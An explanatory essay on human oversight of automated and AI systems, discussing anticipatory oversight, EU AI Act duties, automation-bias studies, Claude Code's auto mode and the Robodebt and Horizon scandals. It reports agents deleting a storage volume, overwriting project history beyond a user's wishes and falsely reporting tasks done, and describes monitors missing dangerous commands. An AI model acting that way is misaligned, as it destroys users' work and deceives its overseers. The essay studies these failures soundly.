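| Before deployment | Refuse to let software suspend payments, or test it on old cases | Any harm from the system, if they decide against it | Problems that appear only in use |
| Limits set in advance | Exempt some payments; halt everything if suspensions pass a daily maximum | Harms they foresaw, and some they didn't | Harms that stay within the limits |
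| Approval of each action | Sign off every suspension | Mistakes visible in a single file | Mistakes in the rules, and patterns across files |
| Veto during operation | Stop one suspension or the whole run | Further harm, once someone notices | Harm already done, or done too fast |
| Correction afterwards | Repay people and repair the rules | Repetition, and lasting loss of money | The weeks without heating money |

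Having a person approve each action is sometimes practical, but it doesn't always prevent errors. Calvert notes that surgical robots usually copy the surgeon's own movements, so the surgeon stays in direct control. A benefits ministry could probably review every case too. At five minutes each, 330,000 reviews would take 27,500 hours, roughly a year's work for 16 full-time officials. But officials checking each file against the same incomplete rules would still have approved the winter payment suspensions. People also often miss the errors that approval is meant to catch.

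A daily maximum might have caught the problem even if no one had foreseen it. But such limits are crude and may stop a system that is working properly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose a more ambitious kind of limit. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which it ought to work. These can differ, as with a hammer, which can injure someone but is meant for nails.

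How much human intervention can wait until after a system acts depends largely on whether people can undo the result. A ministry can repay money. But once the coding agent had deleted the storage volume, the founder of PocketOS could not have reversed the deletion by pressing a stop button. When an action can't be undone, somebody needs the power to intervene before the system acts.

### Anticipatory oversight

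Reactive oversight means watching what a system does and stepping in during or after its actions. Baum and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for AI agents, because an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look sensible.

In one example, the leader of a research group has an agent handle her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask for supervision at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would object if she saw the pattern. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with some reason each time, until confidential work is circulating more widely than she would allow. Approving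 every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to protect what she cares about.

Under anticipatory oversight, she sets the terms before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues call these advance instructions a "normative agenda" and give it four kinds of content, which for this agent might include:

- Purposes: keep the calendar workable, but put students first when requests conflict.
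- Authorisation boundaries: never send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations: weigh the leader's commitment to mentoring when no rule settles a case.
- Escalation triggers: ask her when the stakes are high, the case is unfamiliar, or refusals start to fall mainly on one group.

The escalation triggers bring back reactive oversight at points she has chosen. But she can't write everything down, because exceptions keep turning up. For example, she may let the agent refuse unsolicited requests from journalists, and then one arrives from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues therefore propose a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and perhaps tests it in a simulation. The agent then operates under it. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with the agenda and with what she would have wanted, and revises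 the agenda. When she sees that the agent declined students, she might notice a commitment to mentoring that she had never written down. She can repeat this cycle at different intervals, checking a day's work herself and reviewing longer patterns with the people affected.

The idea draws heavily on engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery. In his account, supervisors plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor the machine, intervene, and learn for next time. Baum and colleagues shift most of the effort from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning. They also compare the agent with a human assistant, who would learn much of this through training and could explain in conversation why mentoring matters. Talking to an agent does not guarantee that its later behaviour will change, so the leader has to make her reasons explicit.

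For the cycle to work, the system must meet three demands.

- Articulability: it must be able to take instructions as reasons that have exceptions and can outweigh one another, and not only as a flat list of rules.
- Inspectability: it must keep records from which the leader can see how its actions, and patterns among them, relate to the agenda. A million explanations that nobody has time to read would not do.
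- Modifiability: her revisions must reliably take effect, and soon enough that the next inspection doesn't cover behaviour from before the change.

These demands also help show who could have prevented a failure. If the leader wrote a careless agenda or skipped the inspections, she has to explain that. If she did her part but the system couldn't act on the agenda or didn't follow it, the provider has to answer for it.

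Baum and colleagues raise the objection that their account could create an illusion of control. A leader could write an impressive agenda, glance at the logs every Friday and change nothing. They call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their account doesn't prevent it, but they argue that it makes theatre easier to recognise. A real agenda contains reasons as well as boxes to tick, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the leader remains answerable even if the paperwork is in order.

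That reply helps only if somebody looks. It might be more telling to check whether an inspection has ever changed the agenda and whether the agent then behaved differently, which is the tracking test again. Inspection also depends on truthful records. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers deliberately tried to make live agents fail and some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The account is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues leave it to experiments to find out how people would actually write such agendas. They also confine it to one person supervising one or more agents, so it would have to be extended to cover a ministry.

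### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make some of these powers compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

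- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Being able to override or stop the system gives a person power over the outcome, while most of the other requirements concern what the person knows. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

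The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

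As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that this law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The timeline lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

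Baum and colleagues think that anticipatory oversight could satisfy Article 14, and that writing the agenda could be one of the deployer's duties under Article 26. It is unsettled whether writing the agenda might modify the system enough to give the deployer the provider's duties as well. An agent that only answers a researcher's correspondence would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would protect the students.

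### Power that exists only on paper

An overseer can have all the powers in Article 14 and still be unable to use them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies that need to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows seniority, but not whether anyone can reverse a decision in practice.

Sometimes people have the power to correct a system, but the correction comes too late. New Zealand's ministry could have corrected the winter payments at any time, but 15 weeks passed between a staff member's question and senior leaders learning the full extent of the problem. In an aircraft, a few seconds can be too long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision-avoidance systems, which pilots can override but defer to by default in split-second emergencies. A correction can also be quick to write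 but slow to take effect, for instance if the developer has to retrain the model first.

An overseer may also face consequences for overruling a system. The recruiting director described a mild version, in which anyone who disagreed with the software had to explain why to the team. A harsher employer might count overrides against a productivity target, or punish mistakes made by overruling the software while excusing those made by following it. Accepting the output would then be the safe choice, even for an overseer who thought it was wrong. It isn't clear how often employers do this. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, but it doesn't expressly protect an overseer who uses that authority and turns out to be mistaken.

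In other cases the system offers no way to make the change that matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores video interviews using candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of how the software computes the scores. Moving the pass mark lets more or fewer people through, but doesn't stop the software from scoring them on their facial expressions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about this kind of control, in which a person can influence part of a process but not the part that matters most morally.

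Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An overseer with only nominal power should therefore carry less of it, and we have to look for someone with real power among those who designed the system or the job. But the overseer isn't always excused. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand, or have others check, whether a cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for being "locked-in" later. Pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

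Deployers can run a similar check by asking an overseer to reverse a harmless decision, timing how long it takes, and noting whose permission the overseer needs. They would learn more from this than from a log with no overrides, which could mean that the software made no mistakes or that nobody was able to correct them.

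## Checking knowledge, time and attention

An overseer who can reverse a decision in seconds still has to know which decisions to reverse. The knowledge condition requires that the people with power over a system could have foreseen what it might do, and had the time and attention to notice when it did. Philosophers disagree about in how much detail a person must foresee a harm. Researchers can measure how much people notice, and people often do poorly.

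### What someone has to foresee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. It seems that John is to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, why it mattered morally, what might follow, and what else he could have done. Philosophers dispute all four requirements, but the dispute about consequences matters most for automated systems. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary might break an arm. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. Many would also accept it as enough that he could reasonably have foreseen this, even if he never thought of it.

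Whoever installed Matthias's adaptive lift meets the knowledge condition for the executive's half-hour wait if people need to foresee only the type of event, but nobody meets it if they must foresee the exact event. Similarly, perhaps nobody at New Zealand's ministry thought of the Winter Energy Payment in time, but people who write rules for suspending benefits can foresee that a rule may apply to a payment it wasn't meant for.

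The type of harm can also be defined too broadly. Everyone can foresee that software will sometimes go wrong, but this doesn't suggest any particular precaution, and if it were enough, the knowledge condition would rule nobody out. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the foreseeable harm was specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, someone who foresees that the rule may suspend a forgotten payment can compare the rule with a list of every payment the ministry makes.

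Different people can foresee different things. The developer of a coding agent can measure how often it runs destructive commands, but doesn't know what each customer keeps on a storage volume. The customer knows what is stored there, but may never have seen the developer's test results. The condition fails unless somebody with power over the system could have combined these two pieces of information.

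### When ignorance is a fault

Most philosophers think that ignorance doesn't fully excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. For example, John might have thrown away the centre's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an act a "benighting act", because it leaves the person unable to see that a later act is wrong.

The idea leads to a regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Zimmerman and others argue that blame for a benighting act requires the same awareness as blame for any other act. To be blamed for throwing the booklet away, John must have known at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he didn't know, he has an excuse for throwing it away too, unless he was to blame for an even earlier failure. Few people neglect a manual fully aware of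 what they are doing, so the argument would excuse many people whom we ordinarily blame.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes "capacitarians", who deny that blame always requires awareness. They hold that people can be at fault for a lapse if they were capable of noticing the problem, had a fair opportunity to do so, and fell below a standard that others could reasonably expect of them. For example, if Frank leaves the stove on and causes a fire, he may be at fault if he simply forgot, but not if he suddenly fell ill. Neil Levy objects that people can't decide to notice things, so unless Frank realises that his mind is wandering, he could remember the stove only by luck. Fernando Rudy-Hiller responds by also requiring that Frank was aware of the risk of a lapse and knew how to prevent one.

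Rudy-Hiller's version seems the most useful for judging overseers. It would excuse a reviewer if nobody had warned them that attention fades over a long session, and it might excuse one who had been warned but couldn't slow the queue. The EU AI Act's requirement that systems help overseers stay aware of automation bias addresses the lack of warning, but it doesn't give reviewers a way to slow the queue.

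A person may be answerable for a lapse even if they aren't to blame for it. Angela Smith argues that someone who forgets a friend's birthday can fairly be asked to justify it, because forgetting can show how little the friend matters to them. Matthew Talbert is more doubtful, since forgetfulness often reveals little about what people value. There seems to be even more reason for doubt when someone misses the five-hundredth alert of the day.

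### What makes an overseer effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this reliably.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Merely watching isn't enough, and neither are "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.
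- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. They don't need to know everything.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep or a seizure can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Someone who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control.
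- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions software might override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person could have the other three things and still make the results worse.

All of these come in degrees, and an overseer is effective if they have enough of each for the setting. Sterz and colleagues define a morally responsible person as one who has the first three, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions.

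Half of this claim is convincing. If people want to prevent a harm and have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so, it's hard to see how they wouldn't be responsible for whether they prevent it.

Culpable ignorance is a problem for the other half. Suppose an overseer skipped the training in March. By August they sincerely want to catch the system's mistakes but can't recognise them. They aren't effective, so the formula implies that they aren't responsible. Most people would say they are, because they skipped the training. Sterz and colleagues could reply that in March the overseer had everything needed to take the training, and so was responsible for skipping it. This reply preserves the formula as an account of direct responsibility at a given moment. But before excusing an ignorant overseer, we would also have to consider how they became ignorant.

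An overseer can be "effective" in this sense and still sometimes miss something. But if nearly everyone in the same position misses it, the position is the more likely cause. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, a job takes away self-control if a normal person couldn't stay attentive in it.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Automation bias can begin as a sensible habit. When a system usually works, it is reasonable to turn to other tasks, but if nothing bad happens for a while, people may stop checking the system at all. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for this. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must agree to every action keep clicking "approve" without reading the requests.

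Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with an automated check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment where the agent asked permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

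Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which AI models judge whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

The testers caught very little that auto mode missed. They refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that they approved. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode let through and made the same decisions, the two together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

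Anthropic sells this product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this may matter a great deal. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four that found no bias all used experts doing work like their own.

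Data from ordinary use suggest that people pay more attention to some questions than others. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may look harder at one question about the overall plan than at a hundred questions about individual commands.

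Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users hadn't been randomly assigned to either mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### From approving to interrupting

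Experienced users are less likely to approve every action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

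This is encouraging, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the change to be slower or to take a different form in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

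Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation. But a rule requiring approval of every action is hard to defend when 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command.

### Doctors who had enough time

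More time doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

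For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The training may have helped, which the study couldn't test without an untrained group, but it wasn't enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores.

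A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion reduced correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The exact figures probably don't carry over to hospitals, because users might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often. Still, the study suggests that automation bias affects experts reading the kind of image they read at work, not only bored online workers.

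Small amounts of extra work can also discourage people from correcting a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Having to write a report after every override could therefore make overseers less willing to intervene, even if nobody penalises them for intervening.

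Better design can recover some of the loss. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the system's output only after they have formed their own opinion, although people like such systems less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different approach on 72 physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how far to trust its recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other AI models, so the physicians still relied partly on AI to check the recommendations.

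### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on a system for long enough may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. But the study was observational, the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking.

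A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between before and after wasn't statistically significant. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the evidence about them is limited. The trial also used a different measure from the earlier study, so a decline in finding very small adenomas might not appear in its figures.

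Doctors may also keep their skill while the tool draws their attention to the wrong things. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) comments on a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas held up well. However, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI as in the group examined with it. The commentary suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so this is a hypothesis, but a hospital that counted only adenomas would not notice such a problem.

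Junior staff may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Of the 52 mostly junior engineers who took part, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). The largest gap was on finding and diagnosing errors, which a reviewer of AI-written code has to do.

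How the engineers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. Some of these groups had only two or three members, and better engineers may ask better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would know a year later.

### How many cases one person can check

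Managers can test part of the knowledge condition with arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer has 420 working minutes a day to approve 600 automated decisions, or 42 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 42 decisions a day, or 7%, with no time left for the rest.

The table shows what changes if the organisation samples cases, makes checks quicker, sends fewer cases to the reviewer, or hires more staff. It assumes that 30 of the 600 decisions are wrong and that a proper check always finds the error.

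| Arrangement | Proper checks a day | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random sample | 42 (7%) | 2.1 |
| One reviewer, random sample, with better records that halve the time per check | 84 (14%) | 4.2 |
| One reviewer, with a filter that flags 42 cases containing 80% of the errors | 42 (7%) | 24 |
| Five reviewers, random sample | 210 (35%) | 10.5 |
| Fifteen reviewers, every case | 600 (100%) | 30 |

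Random sampling is quite good at revealing that something is wrong, but it does little for the people whose cases aren't in the sample. With 30 errors among the 600 cases, a sample of 42 has about an 89% chance of containing at least one. If only six decisions are wrong each day, the chance is about 35% on any one day and about 89% over a five-day week. Sampling therefore makes sense if someone will use the results to repair the system and reopen similar cases.

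The filter seems to make the best use of the reviewer's time, and Sterz and colleagues suggest a similar tool for hiring software, which could set aside evaluations that were obviously fair. But in this example, the filter would miss six errors a day, and nobody would find out about them if the reviewer looked only at flagged cases. One solution is to flag 30 cases instead and spend the other two hours on 12 cases drawn at random from the rest.

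These figures are optimistic, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than ten minutes per case and still followed bad advice. An organisation that can't afford fifteen reviewers could also let the system make fewer decisions. If a single reviewer has to check every decision properly, the limit is 42 decisions a day.

The calculation also helps show who had the relevant knowledge. A reviewer who approves 600 cases a day can't know much about any of them, but whoever set the quota could have worked out how little time each case would get.

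### When the automated check is better

Anthropic's experiment suggests that requiring a person's approval as well as an automated check may add almost no safety if the check catches far more than the person does. It may not add responsibility either. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, someone who has approved 50 prompts and now has about a 5% chance of noticing a dangerous one probably lacks epistemic access or self-control. Their approval would mainly give others someone to blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

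This applies to people who approve a long stream of small, mostly harmless actions, and doesn't show that a careful reviewer is worse than the machine. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check also did less well in a smaller test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, missing nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who really do read every command.

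In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know best what they meant, so it might work better to ask for human approval only when permission is in doubt, which would also keep the number of prompts low.

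Someone must still be responsible when the check fails, most obviously the people who chose it, tested it and decided what it could let through. Sterz and colleagues' account allows both an overseer and a deployer to be responsible for the same risk if both had enough power, knowledge and self-control. Those who choose a check can spend months on the decision instead of 42 seconds. They can also add rules, pick a different product, or keep the agent away from anything they can't risk losing.

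Whether this reply works depends on what people must foresee to be responsible. Someone who adopts a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands can foresee that about 110 in every thousand will get through, but not that one of them will delete a particular customer database. If responsibility required foreseeing that particular deletion, nobody would be responsible for it, however carelessly someone had chosen the check. If foreseeing that type of loss is enough, the customer can ask why a miss rate of 11% was acceptable and why the agent could reach the backups. Requiring only foresight of the type of loss seems much more plausible. We already judge the designers of brakes and medicines by the failure rates they accept, without expecting them to know who will be hurt.

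It isn't always clear who chose the check. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have run in auto mode unless the user had already set a different default. A user who never opened the settings hasn't tested the check, so questions about its miss rate should go mainly to Anthropic, which chose the default and has the test results. The user can still answer for the task they set and the access they gave the agent. At Garner Health, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so the administrators should be able to explain what they knew about the check when they made that decision.

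Those who choose a check also have to keep testing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but a new version of the agent could raise it again. To detect such a change, an organisation needs people who can recognise a dangerous command, or a missed polyp, without help from the tool. An organisation that has lost this skill has to rely on the seller's claims about how well the check works.

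## Checking that people can demand answers and get redress

The forum condition is meant to ensure that organisations explain their automated systems to the people affected. Without it, an organisation can have a named person in charge of a system who knows how often it goes wrong and can correct it, and still never tell those people any of this.

### What a forum needs

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) divides accountability into three stages: the actor informs the forum about its conduct, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement, which may have consequences. The actor must be obliged to take part, so issuing a press release doesn't count.

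Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is only passing on information. They needn't be punishments, and the forum needn't impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, usually can't enforce their recommendations, but a parliament can put pressure on a minister who ignores them. Transparency alone isn't enough. If New Zealand's ministry had put its suspension rules on a website, a pensioner could have read them, but nobody would have had the job of questioning them.

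Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and finds an early version of it in Magna Carta. The charter had 25 elected barons oversee the King of England. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and the barons could back the demand with force. Kun adds a stage in which whoever runs the system changes it, because accountability is meant to protect people from future mistakes as well as judge past ones.

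In Bovens's definition, the consequences fall on the actor. A minister could resign over the suspended payments without any pensioner getting the money back, and this would still count as accountability. The forum condition therefore also requires a remedy. The table shows what a pensioner would need at each stage.

| What the pensioner needs | Stage | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software stopped the payment | Informing | The pensioner blames a clerk, or assumes the decision was right |
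| Records of the rule, the data and who approved them | Informing | A tribunal can only weigh the pensioner's word against the system's output |
| A reason specific enough to dispute | Questioning | "Your entitlement has changed" gives the pensioner nothing to disprove |
| A decision-maker who can restore the payment | Judgement | Staff can only apologise |
| Back payment, and a check for others in the same position | Consequences | The ministry repays only those who complain |

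Checks can easily overlook whether people are told that an automated system is involved. Kun points out that an audit of AI must first establish that there is a system to examine, which isn't always clear.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no income, the scheme would assign them A$500 for every fortnight. They would appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, even if they had declared everything correctly.

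The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for repayment, often through private debt collectors.

People received letters, so they knew the government thought they owed money. But they could disprove an average only by showing what they had earned in each fortnight, which might mean finding payslips from years earlier. The department should have obtained these records before claiming a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from responding at all.

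Those who persisted could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn a debt. The tribunal began questioning the use of averages in 2016. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, gave detailed reasons for concluding that the scheme was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public, so the department avoided bad publicity by not appealing.

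A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* put the number of tribunal cases on income averaging at 424 or more, roughly one for every thousand people with a debt. The tribunal could help the person who appealed, but it couldn't make the department apply the same reasoning to anyone else. The press and public were criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but they couldn't stop it either.

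The Ombudsman opened an investigation in 2017, but one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Another had misled officials in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that four other people it investigated had not. It did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because key admissions they made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. The powers that helped the commission get answers therefore made it harder for a criminal court to punish the officials.

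The commission had at first declined to investigate, and hundreds of people complained. Its inspector then found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports.

Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the steps that failed. The Commission recommended that departments state on their websites that they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended giving people a clear path to review, telling senior officials about tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions, and letting the public read those rulings. Departments would also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

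### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office from 1999. It calculated how much money each branch should have, and it sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, usually a self-employed person who ran the branch, and in many cases prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

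Subpostmasters knew a computer had produced the figures, but many didn't know others were having the same trouble. Some recall Post Office helpline staff telling them they were the only one. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued, and in 2007 a court ordered him to repay about £26,000. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 then bankrupted him.

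The main problem was access to records. Fujitsu held the detailed logs, and a subpostmaster could get them only through the Post Office, which was also the accuser. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so defendants needed evidence that the other side controlled. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs in Horizon and hadn't told the courts. Lawyers for those convicted did not see this advice until 2020.

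Castleton and the defendants in these prosecutions did have a forum. Criminal courts can question witnesses, acquit defendants and order the prosecution to disclose evidence. They still repeatedly reached the wrong result because they relied on the Post Office to say what evidence there was to disclose. The subpostmasters also had a decision-maker with enough power, since the Post Office could have dropped a prosecution or cancelled a demand at any time.

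The breakthrough was a joint lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters, *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

### How long redress took

| | Robodebt | Horizon |
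|---|---|---|
| Period | Debts raised from 2015 to 2019 | Convictions from 1999 to 2015 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Over 900 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for redress, by the inquiry chair's estimate in 2025 |
| Clear warning to the organisation | Carney's first ruling, March 2017 | The barrister's advice, July 2013 |
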